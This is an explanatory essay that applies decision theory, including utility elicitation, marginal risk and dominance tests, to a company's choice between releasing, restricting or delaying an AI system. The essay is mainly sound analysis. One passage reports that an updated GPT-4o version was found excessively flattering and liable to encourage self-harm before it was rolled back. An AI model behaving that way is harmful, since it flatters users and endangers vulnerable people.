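# Choosing whether to release, delay or restrict an AI system with rough utility estimates

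## The release decision and why full preferences are rarely known

A company that has finished training an AI system must decide who can use it and when. It usually has four options. Under general access, the company hosts the model itself and lets all customers use it, so it can monitor their use and withdraw the model. Limited access restricts use to a vetted group, for a stated period or indefinitely. Delay means no outside access for a stated period. Under open weights, the company publishes the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), after which anyone can run or alter the system on their own machines and nobody can recall it. The company's executives or board normally choose. A regulator that can block a release or attach conditions to it faces much the same choice.

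People deciding whether to release, delay or restrict an AI system don't know whether its protections against misuse will hold, and they have to weigh things that have no common unit, such as hours of work saved and lives put at risk. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, handles both difficulties by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, scaled so that one can compare gambles by their average utility. A rough utility model still uses averages, but replaces exact numbers with ranks, ranges or orders of magnitude.

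### Expected utility

Suppose a developer has narrowed its options to general access now or a delay. If it releases the system, the protections will either hold or fail. If it delays, neither happens yet. The developer most prefers a release in which the protections hold, least prefers one in which they fail, and ranks delay in between. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so it can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. Suppose it assigns delay a utility of 0.9 and believes the protections have a 95% chance of holding.

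The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For general access, that is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The outcome of waiting is certain, so its expected utility is 0.9, and general access is the better option. If the chance that the protections hold were only 85%, general access would score 0.85 and the developer should wait.

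A utility of 0.9 for waiting means the developer would be equally content to wait or to accept a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. Utilities can also reflect caution, which average amounts of money cannot. For example, many people would take a sure million over an even chance of two million, though both are worth a million on average.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the expected utility rule in 1944 from assumptions about consistent preferences. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman identified four main ones. Cancellation means that a state of the world in which all options turn out the same should not affect the choice. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Dominance means choosing an option that is better in one state and at least as good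 in every other. Invariance means that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman regarded dominance and invariance as essential to rational choice, thought transitivity open to question, and noted that many theorists had rejected cancellation.

### Questioning people until their utilities are known

Decision analysts, who help clients make large choices formally, obtain utilities by questioning the client, a process called preference elicitation. Their usual tool is the standard gamble. In one form, the analyst fixes a sure outcome and varies the chance p of getting the best outcome rather than the worst in a gamble, until the client has no preference between the sure outcome and the gamble. The utility of the sure outcome is then p. In the other form, the analyst fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. A client who obeys expected utility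 will give answers that imply the same utilities in both forms.

Most large choices serve several objectives. The analyst builds a scale from 0 to 1 for each objective, then asks further questions to find the weights that combine the scales. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) describes the two standard kinds of question. A trade-off question asks how large an improvement on one objective is worth exactly as much as a stated improvement on another, which gives the ratio of their weights. The other kind uses a gamble, and the outcomes it compares can be strange to contemplate. The paper's example is the treatment of deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, where the objectives are to avoid death, bleeding, a clot in the lungs and cost. To find the weight on bleeding, the analyst describes a gamble with a chance p of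 the best result on every objective and otherwise the worst on every objective. The analyst then asks which p would make the gamble exactly as good as the certainty of death, a clot in the lungs and the maximum bill, but no bleeding. The answer in the example was 0.01. The equivalent question for a company's board would compare a gamble with the certainty of serious misuse and stolen parameters, but satisfied customers.

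If the objectives do not interact, total utility is a weighted sum and n objectives need only n weights. But objectives often do interact, because the benefit of wide access, for example, depends on whether the protections hold. Allowing for every interaction takes one weight for each combination of objectives, or 2^n − 1 in total (Ha and Haddawy 1999, *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*). Three objectives need 7 weights, six need 63 and ten need 1,023. Ha and Haddawy note that analysts usually abandon this general form above three objectives, and their impression is that practitioners often assume a simpler form even when the evidence is against it. An AI release easily involves six objectives, so a developer who hires an analyst will probably still get an approximation.

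### Why this seldom suits an AI release

The first difficulty is deciding whose preferences to use, because a board may have no consistent ranking even when each member does. On a board of three, one member might prefer general access to limited access, and limited access to delay. A second, worried about misuse, might prefer limited access, then delay, then general access. The third might prefer delay but think that limited access would give a vetted group an unfair head start, so she ranks general access second and limited access last. Two of the three then prefer general access to limited access, two prefer limited access to delay, and two prefer delay to general access. No set of utilities can represent this cycle, because general access would need a higher utility than limited access, limited access a higher one than delay, and delay a higher one than general access. An analyst could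 get a coherent ranking by asking only the chief executive, but it would reflect the chief executive's preferences rather than the board's.

Even one person's answers change with the wording of the question. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that 600 do. Only 22% chose the certain option. The effect has held up well, and *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* counts reports of it in hundreds of papers. Tversky and Kahneman also describe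 a study of lung cancer treatments in which 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the same figures as death rates. The shift was no smaller among experienced physicians. A board that reads "the filter stopped 98% of dangerous requests" may well lean differently from one that reads "the filter let through one in fifty", and there is no neutral way to describe a delay, because it both prevents harm and withholds a benefit.

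Even when the wording is held fixed, the two forms of the standard gamble disagree with each other. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, gave the same subjects both forms, using the answer to one to set up a question of the other kind, so that anyone with stable utilities would end up where they began. They found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. Their preferred explanation is that people who compare a gamble with a sure thing start to treat the sure thing as already theirs, so the gamble looks like a possible loss. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, added that the utilities obtained depend on the probability used in the question, and that basing each question on the last answer spreads any error and can magnify it.

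*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes a way to measure utilities that does not depend on how people perceive probabilities. Subjects imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. One operation was slightly worse under the first disease, and subjects stated how many years of life it would have to give under the second to make up for that. Each answer became the starting point for the next question, while the sacrifice under the first disease stayed the same. Each step therefore adds the same amount of utility, whatever the subject thinks the odds are. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 years has utility 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

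Twenty of the subjects then valued the three intermediate lifespans by the standard gamble. Their average answers were 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875, and the first was more than double what it should have been. A parallel experiment with money gave averages of 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, which were also too high, though the errors were smaller than for lifespans. The samples were small and the choices hypothetical, and Wakker and Deneffe had to discard 13 of the original 54 people in the lifespan experiment, some because they could not answer or contradicted themselves.

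Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, ran a more thorough test. They paid 65 economics students at the University of Murcia to value two states of ill health by five methods, one per session, with at least a week between sessions. Under expected utility the methods should agree apart from random error, but their results differed significantly for both health states and every length of life tested. For 38 years in the milder state, the median utility was 0.72 when students compared the state, as a certainty, with a gamble between full health and death. It was about 0.49 when both options were gambles, a 35% chance of the same state against a smaller chance of full health.

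*Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) notes that analysts have long had measures to counter inconsistent answers, and a patient client can go back over contradictory replies and settle them. But analysts have no agreed formula for correcting the answers afterwards. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually weigh gains, losses and probabilities, fitted their data best but did not remove all the discrepancies. In *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2010), Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility did well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of their subjects. They also strongly rejected the way prospect theory weights probabilities. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) instead attributes the mismatch between the two standard gambles to how hard the options are to compare.

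Valuing the worst outcomes of an AI release means judging probabilities close to certainty. Suppose a safe release is 1 on the utility scale and a failed one, here a catastrophe, is 0. A board member who is indifferent between waiting and a 99.9% chance of a safe release has implied that the catastrophe, measured from a safe release, is 1,000 times as bad as the delay. If she says 99.99% instead, it is 10,000 times as bad. Those two answers differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the average errors in the lifespan experiment ran from 12 to 28 points. Health researchers can at least set the bottom of their scale at the respondent's own death, as *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* does. Nobody has comparable familiarity with a mass-casualty event that an AI system made possible, and Tversky and Kahneman warned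 that their account of how people value losses might not extend to ruinous ones.

Eliciting full preferences also takes time. Wakker and Deneffe needed only about 20 minutes per person, but they obtained just a few points on a single scale. Bleichrodt and colleagues needed five sessions of about an hour each to value two health states, and got conflicting answers. A board would have to repeat a similar process for each objective and then for the weights, while customers wait and competitors release their own systems. Ha and Haddawy observe that in many problems building the model takes far longer than computing the answer from it, and they give battlefield planning as a case where the decision cannot wait for a full set of utilities.

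### What a choice requires

A developer choosing among four options needs to know which is best, but not by how much, or how it values outcomes that the choice cannot affect. In the example above, general access scored 0.95 and waiting scored 0.9. Any utility for waiting below 0.95 would have led to the same decision, so the board didn't need to estimate it as exactly 0.9. It only had to decide whether it preferred a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst to a certain delay.

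How much the experimental inconsistencies matter depends on the chance that the protections hold. Suppose two ways of asking put the utility of waiting at 0.49 and 0.72, the figures that two methods gave for ill health in Murcia. If the protections have a 95% chance of holding, general access is better on both figures. If the chance is 60%, general access is better on the first figure and waiting is better on the second, so the choice depends on which method the analyst used. When the worst outcome is a catastrophe, the utility of waiting and the chance of a safe release may both be very close to 1, and a tiny error in either can then reverse the choice.

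The developer can also leave some outcomes out of the comparison. Option A has a higher expected utility than option B when the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability under A − probability under B) × utility is greater than zero. An outcome that is equally likely under both options adds zero to this sum, so its utility does not affect the comparison. If a rival's system will cause some harm whether or not the developer releases its own, the developer can compare its options without deciding how bad that harm is. This shortcut relies on the cancellation assumption, so a theorist who rejects cancellation will not accept it.

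Ha and Haddawy showed how far partial information can go in the thrombosis problem, which had 1,022 possible treatment plans. Before anyone had stated a weight, their program discarded every plan that some other plan matched or beat on all four objectives, leaving 91. The relative importance of bleeding and lung clots cut the list to 25, and weighing those two against death cut it to 4, all without asking anyone how much money a life was worth. But they concede in a footnote that the answers collected by then were enough to work out every weight, including the one on cost, so the last two steps used a little more preference information than it seems. The drop from 1,022 to 91 used none of those answers, but it assumes that the four objectives do not interact.

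## Listing the options and scoring outcomes roughly

Before assigning numbers in a rough utility model, the developer has to list its options and the possible states of the world, and specify the time period, whose outcomes count, and what happens if it withholds the system. An option left off the list never gets a score, however careful the later calculations are.

### Options, states and period

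General access covers several options. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to free publication of the weights, data and code. In between, a company can offer the model only through its own app, through an interface that lets customers build it into other software, or with fine-tuning, which lets customers train it further on their own examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several demonstrations that further training can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe before. Some of these demonstrations used the fine-tuning services that companies sell. A developer that might sell fine-tuning should therefore score general access with and without it as two options. A delay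 also needs a length, since the losses from waiting three months and waiting a year differ.

A state is something that affects the outcome but that the developer does not choose. The analysis needs only enough states to separate outcomes that could change the decision. The example below uses two, one in which the protections hold and one in which they fail. Real failures vary in severity, so the developer can use a single harm score that averages over mild and severe ones. With a hosted model, the harm also depends partly on how quickly the company reacts. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, that outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI then restored the previous version.

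The developer should compare the options over the period until it will next revisit the decision. If that is six months, it should compare six months of general access with six months of limited access or delay. But it should count all the harm that access during those months causes, even if the harm appears later. Someone who learns in the fifth month how to make a weapon may use it in the third year. The developer also has to decide whether a delay destroys benefits or only postpones them. If a better model will replace this one next year whether or not the developer delays, the benefits of six months of use are permanently lost.

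The choice of whose outcomes to count can matter more than any of the scores. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of US government measures that would cut the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. They calculate that this would save 181,500 American lives on average. Counting everyone, the figure is at least 5 million, more than 27 times as many. A company that counts only its own revenue and legal liability would find a much smaller benefit than either.

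### Comparing with what would happen anyway

If the developer withholds its system, its customers and any would-be attackers may instead use a rival's model, an older model or a search engine. The relevant harm is therefore the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what these substitutes already make possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers centre their calculations on marginal risk.

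Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of releasing open weights, which also works for any other release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specifying the threat, estimating the risk that exists without the release, examining existing defences, giving evidence of the added risk, considering how hard it would be to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to cyberattacks, bioweapons and other threats, and found that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to measure the marginal risk. The second step is easiest when there is past data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without AI from past frequencies, case studies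 and expert review, but notes that a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system has no such baseline.

The six steps concern harm, and the developer has to treat benefits the same way. Suppose that, without substitutes, general access would bring benefits worth 1 and expected harm of 0.5, so it would be better than waiting by 0.5. If a rival sells a similar system that half the customers and half the attackers would use anyway, both figures halve and general access is still better, by 0.25. But if the rival has better protections, perhaps 80% of the customers would switch to it and only 50% of the attackers could. General access then adds benefits of 0.2 and harm of 0.25, so waiting is better. Substitutes can also make release the better choice. With expected harm of 2, general access would be worse than waiting by 1 without substitutes. If 50% of customers and 80% of attackers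 would switch, it adds benefits of 0.5 and harm of 0.4, so it is better than waiting. Substitutes can therefore change whether release is better than waiting only if they replace benefits and harms in different proportions. A developer that subtracts the harm a rival would cause anyway, but not the benefit the rival would bring anyway, will overstate the case for release.

It is difficult to estimate how much of a system's harm a rival's system would cause anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the claim that a company can relax its protections without increasing total risk once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker protections. For deliberate misuse, the claim holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both. Williams and colleagues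 think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a second careless release adds harm even if a rival has already made one. If each of two systems independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%.

Delay does not remove all the risk either, because someone may steal the unreleased model's parameters. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025, but they say current security may not be enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

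### Small additions across many releases

The main objection to using marginal risk is that many small additions can produce a large total that nobody would have approved. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (for instance, one with the technology of 2023), with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose ten developers release systems one after another, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each release adds 0.1 points relative to a post-AI baseline, but by the tenth release the total is a full percentage point above the pre-AI baseline.

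Stating risk as a percentage increase over the previous system makes it harder to see how much risk has grown overall. If each new system is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk is 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

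For a single developer's choice, though, the post-AI baseline is the right one. The tenth developer cannot undo the first nine releases, and it would misjudge what its own decision changes if it counted their harm as its own. If all ten developers score their own additions correctly, and benefits and harms simply add up, then ten releases that are each worthwhile are also worthwhile together.

This argument fails in a few situations that are quite likely with AI. Each developer may round a small harm down to zero, but ten such harms may add up to a significant one. Harms may also combine, as when attackers use two models together. And a developer's release may lead its rivals to lower their own standards, which makes the developer partly responsible for the extra harm they cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects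 the others to. The developer should therefore put a number on every harm, however small, and include the likely response of rivals. A regulator whose rule applies to all ten developers is deciding on their combined harm, so it also needs the pre-AI baseline.

### Ways of scoring

The easiest way to score outcomes is to rank them, for example by placing delay between a safe release and a failed one. But ranks can't be averaged, so they can't be used to judge whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking. Analysts sometimes turn a ranking of objectives into weights by averaging all the weightings consistent with it. For three objectives, this always gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the top weight is only five and a half times the bottom one. That ratio is far too small if one objective is to avoid mass casualties and another is to please customers.

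Scoring outcomes with ranges takes more work. The developer might estimate that a safeguard failure would be 20 to 200 times as bad as six months of general access is good, then do the calculation with both numbers. This shows disagreement openly, since one board member can supply the low end and another the high end, but people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

Scoring by order of magnitude means rounding each figure to the nearest power of ten. Multiplying then only requires adding exponents, so a probability of 10⁻² and a harm of 10² give an expected harm of 10⁰, or 1. Rounding can make each figure too high or too low by a factor of about 3, so their product can be off by a factor of about 10. That is tolerable if the expected harm is a thousandth of the benefit or a thousand times it, but not if the two are close.

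Other methods use a natural unit. Health economists count quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year of ill health counts as a fraction of a healthy year. Unlike a count of deaths, life-years take account of how long the victims would otherwise have lived. The fractions for ill health usually come from methods like the standard gamble, so they have the same inconsistencies, and life-years don't measure harms such as stolen data or lost elections.

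Money can measure more kinds of outcome. Governments put a monetary value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley explain that officials either ask people or study their behaviour, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. That was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

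*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 a person. Stanford GSB (2026), where Jones works, compares this with US output per person of about $86,000 a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending about 5% of national output annually could be justified, depending on how much risk the spending removes. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

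The calculation multiplies the price people put on tiny risks by a hundred or more. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and few people could pay the $1 million that the same rule implies for a 10% risk. Jones also built a full economic model, in which the answer depends on the shape of people's utility function. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of output a year was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations.

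Figures in dollars look more exact than they are. Shulman and Thornley value their 181,500 lives at $646 billion, using $7 million per life and discounting benefits ten years away at 7% a year. With $11.8 million and 3%, which are also in official use, the same lives are worth about $1.6 trillion. At $100,000 per life-year, they are worth about $412 billion. The highest figure is about four times the lowest, although all three are for the same lives.

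### When crude weights are good enough

There is evidence that rough weights can do nearly as well as exact ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) covers predictions based on several measures, such as predictions of a student's later grades. Regression, the usual statistical method, chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had instead drawn the weights at random, fixing only the correct sign for each. The random weights usually predicted better than expert judges did. Equal weights did better still, and in most of the data sets they beat the regression weights on new cases.

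Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose two measures vary by the same amount and the correct weights are 3 and 1. If the measures have a correlation of 0.5, a score that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.96 with the correct score. If the measures are uncorrelated, this falls to 0.89. If they have a correlation of −0.9, so that whatever does well on one usually does badly on the other, it falls to 0.42.

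Release options are close to that last case, because the option with the most benefit also carries the most risk. In the example below, benefit and safety have a correlation of −0.95 across the three options, so the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to harm. The correct weights may also differ by a factor of hundreds, and equal weighting is a much bigger mistake when the correct ratio is 200 to 1 than when it is 3 to 1. Dawes tested average accuracy over many ordinary cases. A score that is right 999 times in 1,000 passes that test but is useless if the one mistake is a catastrophe. His models also needed someone to know which measures matter and in which direction, and there is no record to check this against for events that have never happened.

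Crude weights are still useful for the ordinary benefits of a release, such as hours saved, revenue and faster research, because these tend to rise together. The developer can then spend its effort on comparing these benefits with the harm.

### The running example

A developer must choose between general access, limited access and delay for the next six months. The example leaves out open weights because the developer could not take them back when the six months end. All the numbers are invented to show the method.

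The developer sets the benefit of six months' general access at 1 and the benefit of delay at 0. It scores limited access at 0.4, because the vetted group includes some of the most valuable users but only a small share of all users. These figures exclude whatever customers would get from rival systems.

Safeguard failure has probability p. If it happens under general access, the loss is H, the harm score, also net of what attackers could do with other tools. Under limited access the loss is 0.1H, since fewer people can exploit the failure and the developer knows who they are. Under delay it is 0, which ignores the risk of theft. For simplicity, users still get the benefit if the safeguards fail, so general access is worth 1 in the good state and 1 − H in the bad one. Its expected utility is

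(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − H) = 1 − pH.

If x is the expected harm pH, the expected utility is 1 − x for general access, 0.4 − 0.1x for limited access and 0 for delay. These utilities depend on p and H only through their product, so a 1% chance of a harm of 200 counts the same as a 2% chance of a harm of 100.

The developer believes that p is between 1% and 2% and H is between 20 and 200, so expected harm x is between 0.2 and 4. Since one unit is the benefit of six months' general access, a failure scored at 20 would cancel the benefit of ten years' general access, and one scored at 200 would cancel a hundred years' worth. If six months' general access were worth $5 billion to users, then at $10 million a life these scores would be equivalent to 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

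| p | H | x | General access | Limited access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of a failure doubles while H, the harm it would cause, stays at 20, general access remains well ahead. If H rises to 200, general access becomes the worst option at either probability. The board's disagreement about how bad a failure would be therefore matters more to the decision than its disagreement about how likely one is.

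## Removing options that other options beat

In the running example, general access scores anywhere from 0.8 to −3, so the developer cannot yet say which option is best. It can still discard an option if another one beats it no matter what the true numbers are. Decision theorists say the better option dominates the worse one. The several forms of dominance differ in how much the developer must know about probabilities and preferences.

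### Dominance in every state

Suppose the developer also considers general access without misuse monitoring, the automated checks that look for dangerous use and close the accounts responsible. Users would get the same benefit, but a safeguard failure would do 20% more harm because the developer would notice it later.

| Option | Protections hold | Protections fail |
|---|---|---|
| General access, monitored | 1 | 1 − H |
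| General access, unmonitored | 1 | 1 − 1.2H |
| Limited access | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.1H |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

Monitored general access is as good as unmonitored general access if the protections hold and better if they fail, so the developer can drop the unmonitored version without knowing p or H. The developer only has to rank the outcomes within each state. This test can't remove any of the other three options, because monitored general access is the best of them if the protections hold and the worst if they fail. In an investment example from Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019), the test removes only one of five stocks, which pays 35, 20 and 23 in three economic scenarios while another pays 37, 25 and 23.

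The test is valid only if the choice does not change the probabilities of the states. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) makes this assumption explicit. Suppose H is 20 and the developer can pay outsiders to report ways around its protections, at a cost of 0.01. In either state it would be 0.01 better off not paying, so not paying seems to dominate. But if the reports help it cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1%, general access is worth 0.79 with the payments and 0.6 without them.

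### Stochastic dominance

Two protections may stop different attacks, and then neither is better in every state. The developer can compare their overall chances instead. Suppose it has estimated these chances for three filters over six months:

| Filter | No incident | Minor incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| C | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Filter A has a 3% chance of an incident, against 5% for filter B, and the same chance of a serious one. A therefore has first-order stochastic dominance over B, which means that for any level of outcome, A is at least as likely as B to do better than that level. A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every utility function that ranks the outcomes in this order. Because the test requires probabilities but only a ranking of the outcomes, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*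 (2018) recommends it for cases where utilities are ill-defined. A also dominates C. The ranking isn't enough to choose between B and C, because C is better only if a serious incident is less than three times as bad as a minor one.

Second-order stochastic dominance also assumes that the decision-maker dislikes risk. Suppose there are two ways to roll out an update:

| Rollout | No loss | Lose $50 million | Lose $100 million |
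|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Staged | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Both options lose $10 million on average, and neither first-order dominates the other, because the staged rollout is more likely to lose something. But the average amount by which losses exceed any threshold is never larger with the staged rollout. For a threshold of $50 million, it is zero with the staged rollout and $5 million with the other option. The staged rollout is therefore better for anyone who prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

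This test needs amounts as well as ranks, and it assumes a dislike of risk, which not everyone has when all the options involve losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 400 certain deaths second-order dominate a gamble that averages 400 deaths, yet 78% of the students who read about deaths chose the gamble. The test can be powerful if a board dislikes risk. If the benefits and harms in the running example were amounts of money rather than utilities, delay would second-order dominate general access whenever expected harm x is 1 or more, because a risk-averse board prefers a certain zero to a gamble that averages zero or less.

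Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that any decision rule that respects dominance, including stochastic dominance, should count as rational, and that expected utility has no special status among such rules. On his view, a board that has discarded the dominated options can choose among the rest however it likes.

### Dominance over a set of utilities

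First- and second-order dominance are special cases of a general test. The developer specifies a set of utility functions that might be right, and option A dominates option B if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them and higher under some. A larger set makes it harder for any option to dominate another. The set can also pair utility functions with different probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, showed that a set of expected utilities can represent the preferences of someone who cannot rank every pair of options, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. If a board is deciding, each member's views could supply one or more entries in the set.

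A few stated preferences can narrow the set a lot. Suppose the board would rather wait than release a system with a 5% chance of safeguard failure. General access is worth 1 − pH and waiting is worth 0, so H must be more than 20. If the board would release at a 0.5% chance, H must be less than 200. These two answers give the range for H in the running example. If the board then says it would wait at a 0.4% chance, H would have to be more than 250. This contradicts the second answer, so the board has to withdraw one of the two.

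Ha and Haddawy apply the same idea to several objectives. Each stated preference puts a linear constraint on the unknown weights, and their program checks whether one option is better under every set of weights that satisfies all the constraints. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, distinguishes three questions about partly specified utilities: whether the stated preferences are consistent, whether they imply that one option is better than another, and whether any utilities that fit those preferences would make a given option the best. He applied his methods to a well-known study of where to put a nuclear plant.

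Even a ranking of the objectives is sometimes enough to rule out an option. In the 1960s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn worked out tests for comparing options when probabilities are known only roughly, such as by rank, and the same arithmetic works for weights. Suppose the board cares most about preventing serious misuse, then about protecting users' data, then about serving customers. Limited access scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on these objectives, and general access scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. Every set of weights in this order is a weighted average of three extreme ones: all the weight on misuse, equal weights on misuse and data, and equal weights on all three. Limited access scores higher under each of the three (0.9 to 0.6, 0.85 to 0.65 and 0.70 to 0.68), so it scores higher under any weights in that order. If general access scored 1 for serving customers, it would win under equal weights,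 and the ranking would not settle the choice.

In *Preference Programming*, Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) cite Weber's *Decision making with incomplete information* (1987), among others, for the advice to check what the available information already supports before gathering more. They point out that if one option is at least as good as another under all the weights and scores still allowed, further statements cannot reverse this, because they only narrow the range of allowed weights and scores. The developer can therefore discard the second option early, provided that nobody later withdraws a statement.

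These methods are less reliable when objectives interact. Ha and Haddawy proved that an option with a better average on every objective is better overall if utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, or if the objectives vary independently under each option. Otherwise it may be worse. They give an example with two objectives, which here could be usefulness and safety. If a system is worthless without both, its utility could be one score times the other.

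| Outcome | Usefulness | Safety | Utility | Chance under plan 1 | Chance under plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Safe but useless | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fair on both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Plan 1 averages 1/2 on both usefulness and safety, while plan 2 averages 5/12 on each. But plan 1 always has a utility of 0 and plan 2 has an expected utility of 1/18, so comparing the averages would remove the better plan. AI filters often block useful requests along with dangerous ones, so usefulness and safety are unlikely to vary independently. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that users keep their benefit when the safeguards fail, so benefits and harms add up.

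### Removing options in the running example

The expected utility of limited access is 0.4 − 0.1x, and delay is worth 0. Over the board's range of x, from 0.2 to 4, limited access is better than delay everywhere except at 4, where they are equal. Limited access therefore dominates delay, although it is worse than delay in the state where the protections fail. But if the board thought p could be as high as 2.1% rather than 2%, x could reach 4.2, and the developer could no longer rule out delay. The scores also leave out the value of anything the developer might learn while it waits.

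The case for removing unmonitored access also depends on a small difference in estimated benefit. Monitoring may annoy users with false alarms or put off those who want privacy. If the benefit without monitoring is 1.05 instead of 1, unmonitored general access is worth 1.05 − 1.2x, which is more than the 1 − x of monitored access when x is below 0.25. At x = 0.2 it is the best option, at 0.81 against 0.80 for monitored access. A 5% difference in benefit, which few developers could measure in advance, is enough to stop monitored access from dominating it. Similarly, safeguards that attackers can remove are better than none only if the harm they prevent before removal outweighs the benefit users lose.

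### Options that no rival beats but that are never best

Suppose the developer also considers half access, in which it offers the system to a random half of its users. If this halves both the benefit and the harm, half access is worth 0.5 − 0.5x.

| x | General access | Half access | Limited access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
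| 4 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

No single option beats half access across the whole range of x. Half access is better than general access when x is above 1, better than limited access when x is below 0.25, and better than delay when x is below 1. But it is never the best option, because general access is better whenever x is below 1 and limited access is better whenever x is above 0.25.

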